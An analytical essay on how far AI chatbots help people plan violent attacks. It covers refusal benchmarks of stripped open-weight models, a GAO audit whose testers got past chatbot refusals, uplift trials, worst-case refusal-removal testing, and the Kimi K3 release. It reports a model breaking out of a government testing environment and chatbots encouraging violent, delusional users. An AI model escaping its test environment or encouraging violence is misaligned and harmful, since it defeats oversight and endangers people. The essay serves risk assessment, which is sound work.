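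Both runs included stripped models. The two in the pilot complied with 89% and 100% of requests, and every stripped model in the October run failed. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) compares the original and stripped versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The original scored 97 out of 100, a clear pass on points, and the stripped version scored about 3.

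This comparison is the benchmark's most useful result for anyone deciding whether to publish weights. Meta's refusal training worked very well on the copy Meta released but gave almost no protection once someone had altered that copy. The stripped version could hardly have done worse even if the original had scored 60. A developer who wants to know what will circulate after release therefore needs to test a stripped version too.

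The benchmark mainly measures what a model is willing to say, so a score near zero does not mean that the answers were dangerous. An 8-billion-parameter model knows far less and makes more mistakes than the largest systems, so a copy stripped of its safeguards may answer every question but answer many of them badly.

Meta replied that its models undergo safety evaluations and that its policies forbid harmful uses. That reply is consistent with the score of 97 but does not address the score of 3, because people who strip a model's safeguards ignore the policies. The October research also found more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face that advertised uncensored or unprotected models. NPR counted about 6,000 using the narrower label "abliterated". Many repositories may hold copies of the same model. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the researchers found no evidence that terrorist or extremist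 groups were using the models they had tested.

### Was open against closed the dividing line?

Tech Against Terrorism concluded from the pilot that whether a model was open or closed did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones. Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. The two stripped models and two models from the French company Mistral came last.

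The ranking shows that an open-weight model can refuse as reliably as a closed one, but only four of the 27 models were closed, too few to establish that the two groups are equally safe on average. In a hypothetical example where compliance rates within each group typically lie about 20 points from the group's average, chance alone could shift the difference between the two averages by about 22 points in either direction, so the pilot could have missed a large gap.

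The makeup of the groups complicates the comparison further. The 23 open-weight models included the two stripped ones. If the other 21 complied with 25% of requests on average, adding the stripped pair would raise the group's average to 31%. Including the pair makes sense for measuring what the public can download, but not for measuring how carefully developers train their open-weight models, since no developer made the stripped versions. The open-weight group also contained small models, which may refuse less reliably for reasons unrelated to their release.

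Most importantly, the pilot compared models only on their answers to a single question. A closed model's other advantages appear over time, when the company notices a suspicious account, repairs a weakness or withdraws a version. Nobody has stripped copies of Claude to test, because Anthropic has not published the weights. The benchmark's results for stripped models are therefore strong evidence that openness matters. A well-trained open-weight model may refuse as often as a closed one on the day of release, but a month later the closed model may have improved while altered copies of the open one answer everything.

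### The US government audit

GAO investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, and ran each test once. All four produced plans that GAO judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours.

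In every test, the platform at some point refused, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got past these safeguards each time.

GAO checked the quality of the answers more thoroughly than the other testers did. Its staff did research, visited sites and consulted experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked an obstacle at the site. GAO still considered the plans viable, but someone without its resources might not have found the mistakes until it was too late to correct them.

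The audit shows that a determined and competent team could get this kind of help from each of the four leading hosted chatbots, but it does not measure how often such attempts succeed. If every attempt had the same chance of success, four successes in four attempts would be consistent with a chance as low as 40%. One success on a platform is little evidence of how often further attempts there would work. GAO also withheld which platform gave which result, so readers cannot use the audit to rank them.

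The results also don't show what would have happened to a real plotter. A suspension that would only inconvenience a tester could, for someone actually planning a bombing, lead a reviewer to read the conversation and call the police. GAO measured whether its investigators eventually got a plan, so a company whose staff noticed the plot halfway through would have scored no better than one whose staff noticed nothing. This matters when comparing hosted chatbots with a model on a private computer, where there is no account to suspend.

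GAO says the information was not new, but the platforms combined it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. All four tests used a chatbot, so the longer time is an estimate, not a measurement.

Google objected that GAO had tested earlier models. According to Mascaro, Anthropic conceded that a persistent tester who lies about the purpose of a request can extract harmful answers, and said it took the finding seriously but could not verify it. This is partly because GAO redacted specific results to prevent misuse, although ABC News reports that GAO shared findings with companies that asked. Outside researchers have no such access, so they rely on the auditors' judgment of what was feasible.

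### How far the results can rank chatbots

In *Killer Apps*, Claude refused 68% of the time and My AI 54%. Each gave only 72 responses, so chance could explain the difference. A school or company choosing between them can't be sure from these results which is safer.

The usual way to express the uncertainty in a measured refusal rate is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. For a refusal rate *p* measured on *n* independent responses, the interval is approximately *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For Claude, with *p* = 0.68 and *n* = 72, the interval is 57% to 79%, a margin of about 11 points. For My AI, it is 43% to 66%, a margin of nearly 12 points.

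The intervals overlap, but the two products could still differ, so an interval for the difference is more informative. It runs from about 2 points in My AI's favour to about 30 points in Claude's. Claude was probably more cautious, but the test does not firmly establish this.

The true uncertainty is larger because the 72 responses came from 18 scenarios, four from each, and a chatbot that refuses one question in a scenario is likely to refuse the next. If the correlation between responses in the same scenario were 0.5, the 72 responses would carry only about as much information as 29 independent ones. Claude's interval would then widen to between 51% and 85%, and My AI's to between 36% and 72%. Both chatbots faced the same scenarios, so comparing them scenario by scenario might recover some of the lost precision.

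The bottom of the table has the same problem, since Perplexity's 100% and Meta AI's 97% differ by only two responses. But the difference between Perplexity and Claude is far too large for chance to explain, even with the wider intervals. The test can therefore sort chatbots into groups but can't reliably rank them within a group.

More responses would narrow the intervals but would not fix a deeper problem, which is that a refusal rate counts every answer as equally bad. Tech Against Terrorism warns that "a refusal rate is not a safety rating" and that severity matters more. In *Killer Apps*, for example, Perplexity gave help most often, but only Character.AI explicitly encouraged violence, and it is not obvious which should worry a parent more.

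The order can reverse, as in an invented case where two chatbots each receive 100 requests. A minor answer repeats facts anyone could look up, and a serious answer gives specific, correct help that would advance an attack.

| Chatbot | Refusals | Minor answers | Serious answers | Harm score if a serious answer counts 10 times as much | Harm score if it counts 3 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
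| A | 90 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 39 | 1 | 49 | 42 |

Chatbot A refuses far more often than chatbot B, so it would rank as safer by refusal rate. But if a serious answer counts ten times as much as a minor one, A does about twice as much harm as B. A is still safer if a serious answer counts only three times as much, and the order changes at a little more than four times.

A test cannot determine how much weight to give each kind of answer, because that depends on how much the answer would help a real attacker. Testers can publish the number of answers at each level of severity, so that readers who disagree about the weights can make their own rankings.

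## Judging whether the help adds anything to what an attacker could find anyway

A chatbot can help plan an attack without making any difference to it. A man who wants to kill his manager could find much of what he needs with a search engine, and he already knows some of it, such as when the manager gets to work. A refusal might delay him by no more than an evening. OpenAI made a similar point after the Las Vegas explosion, when a spokesperson said that ChatGPT had answered with "information already publicly available on the internet" and had added warnings, according to Mother Jones (2026).

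### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much a chatbot's help raises a person's chance of success above what it would be with the best alternative. If a man has a 30% chance of making a workable plan with a search engine, his best alternative, and a 36% chance with a chatbot, the uplift is 6 percentage points. If he would have succeeded without the chatbot, or failed even with it, the uplift is zero, however detailed its answers were.

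Marginal risk is the risk that a release or deployment adds to that from existing tools. It covers everyone who might misuse the model, so a small uplift can matter if many would-be attackers get it. It also depends on what else they can use. If a rival chatbot already gives the man a 35% chance, a new one that gives him 36% adds one percentage point, even though its uplift over a search engine is 6 points.

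The test comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who wanted to know how much risk open-weight models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. They adapted a method that computer security specialists use to analyse threats. It has six steps, applied here to the man with the grudge:

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the attacker, the method and the attacker's resources. One employee with a gun he already owns is a different threat from a cell trying to build a bomb.
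2. Establish the existing risk. People attacked their managers long before chatbots existed, so the analyst needs to know how often it happens without the model.
3. List the existing defences, such as gun laws, workplace security and colleagues who report a threat.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Given the existing risk and defences, the analyst asks what the model adds. If the man has the gun and knows the building, it may add nothing.
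5. Ask how easily people could defend against any new risk. Threat-assessment teams could start asking about chatbot use, for instance.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as whether next year's models will be much better at planning.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier analyses of misuse and found six of them incomplete. None of the seven dealt with shootings, stabbings or bombings. The framework does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because the new models made such images much easier to produce and nobody could withdraw the models. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too.

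The baseline chosen in the fourth step can determine the answer. An analyst who compares an open-weight model with a hosted chatbot has to account for the hosted chatbot's real safeguards, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that these work. They also say the framework is not enough on its own to make a release decision, because it does not weigh benefits against risks and covers only the risks someone has thought of.

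### The search-engine objection

The argument against worrying about chatbots is that they add little, because the information is public and a motivated person will find it. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies that support this for biological attacks. In those studies, language models did not significantly improve people's access to the necessary information compared with the internet. But the argument also assumes, without stating it, that information is all a chatbot provides.

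The first premise holds for most single facts but is weaker for a whole plan, because someone still has to choose the relevant facts, fit them to a place and a date, and notice what is missing. Andrea Ringrose, a threat-assessment practitioner in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that people can now get a plan in minutes that they "otherwise would have been incapable of assembling themselves". GAO's auditors similarly thought that the platforms had helped people assemble information but had not given them new information. This help matters more for a bombing, which has many parts that must work together, than for a shooting by a man who takes his own gun to his old office and has very little to assemble.

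The usual reply to the second premise is that chatbots make information faster and easier to find. Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, conceded to DW that a determined person will eventually find most information, but said that people who lacked time, resources or ability can now get much further. The premise is about motivated people, but some would-be attackers are only moderately motivated and might give up if they had to spend a boring week on research.

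Most attackers who go through with it do not seem to be short of time. A Rockefeller Institute of Government study of mass shootings (2026) found that perpetrators spent about ten months planning on average, where the length was known. Saving a week would shorten that by about 2%. However, planning times ranged from the same day to several years. An FBI study of 63 active shooters, summarised by School Transportation News, found that 77% planned for at least a week, so up to a quarter may have planned for less.

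Quick answers could matter more to those people, or just before an attack. Chat logs obtained by a Florida television station indicate that the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 asked ChatGPT a basic question about operating his gun roughly three minutes before he began firing. The answer was surely public, but nobody can tell from the logs whether a search engine would have given it to him just as fast or he would have had to read through several pages first.

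The second premise also assumes that someone who finds the information can use it. Researchers on terrorism distinguish explicit knowledge, which can be written in a manual, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Broekaert and Clarke describe how the Islamic State's vehicle bombs declined in quality towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died. Any manuals the group had did not make up for the loss. A chatbot might narrow this gap by correcting the user's mistakes, which a manual cannot do, but it can also make mistakes that a beginner would struggle to notice.

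Hadley's main objection, as he told DW, is that finding a manual is very different from having "a bomb-making coach". A coach remembers the plan and can keep someone going when they have doubts. On this view, it is a mistake to look for a single answer that makes a harmless person dangerous, because small pieces of help can add up over a long conversation. That is plausible, but much harder to test than a claim about a single answer.

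### Comparing answers with web searches

In its July pilot, Tech Against Terrorism tested whether chatbots gave more help than a web search would. For each request, software ran the equivalent searches and gathered what a competent person could have found in a comparable time. The organisation then graded how far the chatbot's answer went beyond those results. It found that about a third of responses gave usable uplift by this measure.

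Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public material, and nine gave answers that were accurate and specific enough to act on. These results weaken the first premise of the objection, at least for these weapons. They provide much less evidence about knives and guns, where accurate information is easier to find and attackers need less of it.

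The comparison depends on what counts as available. Tech Against Terrorism counts information as added help if a web search does not "easily" find it, so an answer that a patient person could piece together in a weekend might still qualify. A real attacker might search less well than the software, in which case the chatbot would add more than the grade suggests. It would add less if he had a friend who served in the army.

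Ordinary search is becoming a less useful baseline because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so comparing a chatbot with today's search partly compares one AI system with another. A comparison with search as it was in 2020 measures what chatbots in general have added.

Even with a perfect baseline, grading the answers would not show whether a would-be attacker would understand them, believe them and carry them out, or whether a lack of information had been stopping him. Even excellent instructions don't help someone who can't get the materials. So even if a third of responses give uplift, we can't infer that attacks would rise by a third, or by any particular amount.

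### A trial that measured people

An experiment can measure uplift directly by giving a chatbot to some people and not others, then comparing how often each group succeeds. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using chatbots.

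The participants then worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a chatbot.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a large effect, even though the similar rates appear to support the sceptics. The result is compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

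The partial results were more favourable to chatbots. In the chatbot group, 69% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The chatbot group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

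Other results also bear on the replies to the search-engine objection. The chatbot group asked for their first materials sooner, but asked for the correct ones about as often as the other group. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required choosing pieces of DNA. Participants who used chatbots more did not do better. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, which suggests that video may be the best alternative for practical skills.

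During the trial, people without a chatbot also became more convinced that one would have helped them, while those with one became less convinced that it did. Specialists and skilled forecasters had overestimated the effect too, expecting 27% of the chatbot group and 12% of the others to complete the core tasks. Their error is a reason to be careful with any expert's opinion that an answer "would help" an attacker, including the opinions behind the web-search comparison and GAO's audit.

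The models in the trial were the best of mid-2025 and have since been overtaken, so its estimates are more likely to understate than overstate what current models add. Applying them to violence takes more guesswork. A shooting takes far less skill than virology, so a chatbot has less to teach, but the attacker can also act on its advice without months of practice. In the trial, the clearest gain came on a task that more than half of the beginners could manage without a model's help, and the hardest tasks stayed hard. If violence follows the same pattern, chatbots would add little to a knife attack and not enough to make a very complex attack feasible, and the cases to worry about would be attacks of intermediate difficulty.

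### Why nobody can run the same trial for violence

No ethics board would let researchers ask volunteers to prepare a massacre, and the volunteers would be poor stand-ins for real attackers because they would have no wish to carry it out. Testing whether a chatbot encourages violence would be worse, because researchers would have to find people with violent thoughts and give some of them a chatbot that might make those thoughts stronger.

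A trial that only observed people would need to be very large. If one in 100,000 people would attack someone in a given year and a chatbot doubled that rate, researchers would need about 2.4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. They would also need a way to keep the millions of people in the control group from using chatbots.

Researchers can still measure parts of the question by using the closest substitute, a harmless task with a similar structure. Hong and colleagues did this to avoid asking anyone to make a dangerous virus. For example, volunteers could repair an unfamiliar machine or plan a complicated event in a town they do not know, with some using only search and others using search and a chatbot. This would show how much chatbots help ordinary people plan, but it would leave out fear, secrecy and the difficulty of getting a weapon.

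GAO's audit could become another substitute if a second team of equal skill made plans using only search, and experts graded both teams' plans without knowing which team wrote them. The plans would be dangerous to keep, so only a government body could reasonably do this. After real attacks, investigators could search seized devices and record which chatbot answers the attacker acted on and whether he had found the same information elsewhere. That evidence would come from real attackers, but only from those who were caught or carried out their plans.

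### Efficiency or transformation

Sceptics also argue more broadly, without relying on any test, that terrorists rarely work at the frontier of knowledge. They choose tools that are cheap, reliable and close at hand, and they innovate by finding new uses for everyday things. For years after 2001, governments warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and later of devastating cyberattacks, while terrorists used knives and vehicles. The sceptics therefore expect chatbots to save attackers time on research and propaganda without giving them new abilities. They add that preparing for imagined catastrophes takes money and attention away from ordinary protection.

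CSIS similarly expects AI to reinforce existing trends, such as attacks by individuals, rather than create entirely new forms of terrorism. Rueben Dass told DW that he expects more attacks to involve AI, but does not expect it to make attacks more successful or much more numerous. The public cases that Wells reviewed up to September 2025 fit this view.

Hadley accepts nearly all of this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. If terrorists prefer simple and available tools, he argues, they should like a stripped model on a private computer. Broekaert and Clarke summarise a well-known list by the scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, which says that technologies that attract violent extremists tend to be easy to get, fairly cheap, portable, concealable and simple to use. A stripped model has most of these qualities, and on a private computer no company can see what the user asks.

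This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that terrorists will ignore such models, but it is weaker against the claim about efficiency. The list predicts which tools terrorists will adopt, not how much harm the tools will add, and even a kitchen knife has every quality on it. Hadley also has in mind a stripped version of one of the most capable models, which would not fit on an ordinary home computer. The small models that do fit are less reliable, and reliability is one of the qualities terrorists are thought to want.

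However, the sceptics' test is too strict if it treats efficiency gains as harmless. Broekaert and Clarke think AI only moderately worsens the more likely kinds of misuse, such as planning and propaganda, but that "small incremental efficiencies" can build up into large effects. A tool that helped one plotter in twenty finish a plan he would otherwise have abandoned would still lead to deaths, even though it would not transform terrorism.

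### Encouragement and the path from grievance to attack

Information and encouragement add to risk in different ways. Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack and half succeed. A chatbot that improves their plans enough to raise the success rate to 55% causes five more successful attacks. A chatbot that provides no new information but persuades ten more people to try also causes five. Comparing chatbots with web searches could reveal the first effect but would miss the second.

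Threat assessment practitioners judge whether someone who worries others is moving towards violence. They describe a path from a grievance to the idea of violence, then to research and planning, then to preparation. HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* suggests that a chatbot can act early on this path by turning a person's diffuse anger into something closer to an intention. Most people with a grievance never go further, so even a small push at this stage could matter if it reached enough of them.

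The FBI study gives some idea of who goes further. The 63 shooters it covered had no common demographic profile, but 50 had an identifiable grievance, and nearly half of those had also experienced a triggering event, according to the insurer Church Mutual. About two-thirds had a particular person or people in mind when they arrived. ASIS International's *Portrait of a Shooter* reports that people had noticed signs concerning the shooter's mental health in 62% of cases and problems dealing with others in 57%.

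Many attackers tell someone about their plans beforehand, which practitioners call leakage. The FBI found it in 56% of its cases, and the Rockefeller Institute of Government found it in 85.7% of its own, most often in face-to-face conversation. The studies covered different attackers, so the difference does not show that leakage has become more common. Both suggest that an attacker's friends, relatives and colleagues often have a chance to object or call for help.

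*The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) argues that analysts treat AI as a tool attackers use and overlook its role as an environment that changes how attackers think. Varga proposes five mechanisms for this change. The chatbot tends to agree with the user, the user may grow attached to it, extreme statements come to seem normal when they go unchallenged, nobody else sees the conversation, and the user experiences the resulting beliefs as his own. Varga acknowledges that the recent cases do not prove a single causal pathway. He also founded a company whose software monitors such conversations, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

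Practitioners have seen something like this in confidential cases. One with psychiatric expertise described about half a dozen to Mother Jones and said that technical answers gave insecure people "a feeling of power". If he is right, information and encouragement are hard to separate, because an answer that anyone could have looked up may still embolden the person who gets it. A month later, Mother Jones (2026) reported that advice and flattery from chatbots had sped up planning in cases where others had intervened before any violence. But practitioners see only people who have already alarmed someone, and they cannot observe how those people would have behaved without a chatbot.

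Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. They found 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then take revenge with her beside him.

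The paper gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged violence after such messages, a third of cases in one place and 17% in another. The lower figure may be an error, since it nearly matches the 16.7% of cases in which chatbots discouraged violence. Both figures are far too high for a product sold to the public, but neither is an estimate for all users, because the participants were volunteers, many from a support group, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. Most of the conversations were also with GPT-4o, the model with the flattery problem.

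A chatbot can also make violence less likely. In *Killer Apps*, Claude usually tried to talk the user out of violence, and a lonely person might hear that from nobody else. To estimate how much a chatbot's encouragement adds, a researcher would need to know whom the person would have talked to instead. Even a fairly cautious chatbot could make an attack more likely if it replaced a brother who took the threat seriously, or less likely if it replaced a forum that celebrates mass shooters.

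## Deciding whether to publish the weights

A developer who is unsure how much a chatbot helps people plan violence can release it as a hosted product, watch how people use it and change it if something goes wrong. If the developer publishes the weights instead, other people can run the model themselves and remove its refusals, the developer cannot see how they use it, and nobody can recall the copies.

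Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can never close an open one. A mistaken release is therefore permanent, whereas delaying unnecessarily means losing some months of benefits. The harm from a bad release may still fade, since better models soon overtake an old one and give a would-be attacker less reason to choose it. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights.

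### What happens to the refusals

Removing a model's refusals is cheap and common. The best measurement of the effect is in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a Drexel University study that searched Hugging Face for models whose labels suggested weakened safeguards. By September 2025 it had found 8,608 repositories, about 0.4% of everything on the site. It tested 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones on 50 requests about subjects such as fraud, criminal instructions and election disinformation. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the modified ones with 80.0%.

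Both percentages describe the 25 tested models, not the 8,608 repositories. The 20 modified models were not a random sample, since selection favoured large, recent models from different families. But the 61-point gap is far too wide for chance to explain, because scores within each group were typically only about 12 points from that group's average. One DeepSeek model raised the unmodified average by complying with 39% of requests as released, while the other four averaged about 14%.

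The study is only indirect evidence about violence because its requests covered many kinds of harm. But in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, where every request was about terrorism, the two models stripped of their safeguards complied even more often.

The modified models seem to have lost little quality. About 0.6% of their responses were errors and 2.6% were nonsense, while the unmodified models produced neither. However, the grader checked only whether a model complied, so a confident but wrong answer about explosives would have counted as full compliance. Compliance had no clear relation to model size. Some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion, although the smaller ones presumably contained less knowledge.

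The number of models stripped of their refusals has grown quickly, but the published counts measure different things. An NPR report carried by WYSU gives a rise from about 600 "abliterated" models in 2024 to more than 6,000 in 2026, which covers only one method of removing refusals. The Drexel study searched for many labels, including "roleplay", so its higher count from 2025 does not mean that the number has since fallen. The tenfold rise in the NPR figures may partly reflect people switching methods or uploading copies. The Drexel study found that growth had slowed by the summer of 2025 and attributed this to fewer notable new models for people to modify.

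Downloads are even harder to interpret. Hugging Face recorded about 43 million downloads of the models in the study, slightly more than for a single popular model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The site does not publish how many people downloaded them, and one person may download the same file many times. Twenty accounts uploaded the models that made up 86% of the downloads, and most of these accounts were apparently run by individuals or small teams.

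### Testing the worst case

Developers often report how frequently the released version of a model refuses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the first open-weight model from the company Reflection, reports that the model refused 88.9% of harmful requests, counting answers that steer the user elsewhere as refusals. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of six open-weight models, describes 88 safety tasks that its developers gave each model. These scores are useful to a company that wants to build a product on the model, but they are almost no help in predicting what a copy will do once its safeguards have been removed.

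Before publishing the weights, a developer can run a worst-case test, in which it acts as the attacker, removes the safeguards from its own model and measures what the model can then do. The best-known example is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first produced a version that kept its general ability but refused close to 0% of unsafe requests. They then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI did not release either version.

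According to the model card, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise the model's capabilities to the level OpenAI's safety rules call "High", and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. In biology, "High" means giving a novice meaningful help, beyond what existing tools offer, towards creating a known biological threat. A yes to either question would have been a reason not to release the weights.

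Each question needs its own baseline. For the absolute level, Wallace and colleagues used o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below "High". For the advance over existing open models, they used three Chinese models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The worst-case version scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it led by one point. It was generally the most capable open model, but on most tests at least one existing open model scored close to the ordinary gpt-oss. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the worst-case version scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web access. The extra hacking training made little difference, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached "High", and the company published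 the weights.

Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same extra training as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already get and overestimated what gpt-oss added. But they may also have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because their training dataset was fairly small, their tools were simple, and an attacker might restore some of the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out before training. OpenAI was also evaluating its own model, although SecureBio took part in some of the tests.

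A rule that limits only the advance over existing models also allows risk to build up through a series of small steps. Suppose the best public model scores 50 on some dangerous task, and developers agree not to publish anything that beats the current best by more than 5 points. If each new release is 4 points better than the last, the score reaches 90 after ten releases without anyone breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

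Tse and colleagues report that no risk thresholds specific to open-weight models exist, and argue that the warning level should be lower for these models than for closed ones. This makes sense because a hosted model that is slightly too dangerous still has filters and account reviews around it.

### Why violent planning has been left out

OpenAI's study covered biology and hacking. No developer seems to have published a similar test for shootings, stabbings or bombings. Tech Against Terrorism has come closest by testing models stripped of their safeguards, but outside parties made those models after the weights were public.

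The omission is partly reasonable. A worst-case test is expensive, and developers have used it where one successful attack could kill thousands of people. Someone planning a stabbing would also learn very little from a model. But a stripped model could still help plan a more complicated attack, or encourage someone who is wavering. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, told NPR that the encouragement worried him more. He had seen stripped models respond enthusiastically to the idea of building a bomb.

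A test for violent planning would cost less than OpenAI's. In the biology study, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web browsing, and a model needs no special laboratory knowledge to help plan a shooting. A developer could therefore remove refusals from a copy of the model and skip most of the specialised training. Because the copy would agree to nearly everything, experts would grade whether its answers were correct and specific rather than how often it refused. Volunteers could use it on harmless planning tasks, and testers could play a person with a grievance in long conversations to see whether the model encouraged him.

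The developer should compare the new model with the best stripped model that already runs on the same kind of hardware, used together with an ordinary search engine. It should hold back the weights if the new model gives clearly more answers that would advance an attack, or encourages violence clearly more often. The developer also needs a fixed limit on both, for the reason given in the example of the ten releases. Tests can't determine where to set that limit, because it depends on how much risk the developer judges acceptable.

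### What was known about Kimi K3

The release of Kimi K3 shows how much the public may know when a very capable model can no longer be recalled. Moonshot, a Beijing company, unveiled the model in mid-July 2026. According to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026), K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, and the company said it performed close to the level of Anthropic's Fable. At first K3 was available only as a hosted model. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*.

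Four days earlier, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for such work, and step 28.5 for the leading US models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

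K3 was therefore well behind the best closed models and clearly ahead of the best open one. By the standard of OpenAI's second question, applied to hacking, the release advanced what open models could do, but Moonshot still published the weights.

The assessment did not cover violence. When the weights came out, there seems to have been no public test of how much K3 would help someone plan a physical attack, either as released or with its safeguards removed. Anyone who wanted to judge that risk had to guess from K3's general ability.

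On 7 August, eleven days after Moonshot published K3's weights, The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported that K3 had broken out of a British government testing environment. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had done similar things, so K3's behaviour was not unusual. But Moonshot could change only its own copy in response, while a company that only hosts its model can change the version everyone uses.

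Moonshot was more careful about hacking in October, when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company's aim not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data. In the company's own test of exploiting software flaws, the new model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

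Comparing 81% with 90.5% is good practice because it shows what the precaution achieved. But the new model was still more than twice as successful as K3, whose weights had been public for only three months. Moonshot's aim allows this because "absolute frontier" includes closed models whose developers can still ban users. A developer would also struggle to take the same precaution against violence, because hacking is a fairly distinct body of knowledge, whereas what an attacker needs to know about guns, buildings and crowds appears throughout news reports, novels and history books.

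### Does one more release add anything?

Developers can defend a release by saying that similar weights are already public. If an attacker can already download a model with its safeguards removed, a second one of the same quality gives him nothing new, and withholding it would only deprive honest users. This argument is sound when the new model offers an attacker similar capabilities, is about as easy to use and needs similar hardware.

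Hardware matters most for attackers like those in the known cases, who usually act alone. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The most common repository size in the Drexel study was 15.8 gigabytes, about a hundredth of that, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. A lone attacker with a laptop can't run K3. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from groups with money and expertise.

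Such a man could rent time on a hosting company's servers, but the company could notice him. In October 2025, the Drexel study found only one stripped model among the 529 available through OpenRouter. Hosting companies may have become more willing to offer stripped models since then.

The size of a model can matter more than its intelligence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose existing small stripped models give a sound answer to 40% of an attacker's planning questions. A giant new model raises this to 80%, but only one would-be attacker in 1,000 can run it. A new small model raises it to just 50%, but one in five can run it. Averaged over all would-be attackers, the giant model adds 0.04 percentage points and the small one adds 2, or 50 times as much. The two governments nevertheless tested K3, and frameworks like the one by Tse and colleagues cover only models near the frontier.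 Focusing on those models is the right priority for hacking and biological weapons. For shootings and homemade bombs, a modest improvement in a model that runs at home may deserve more attention.

Large releases can also lead to better small ones. The DeepSeek model that complied with 39% of requests in the Drexel study was a small Alibaba model further trained on text generated by DeepSeek's much larger R1. It gained some of R1's ability and refused much less than the other unmodified models. One case does not prove that such training weakens refusals in general, but it does show that people can eventually get some of a giant model's ability without the hardware needed to run it.

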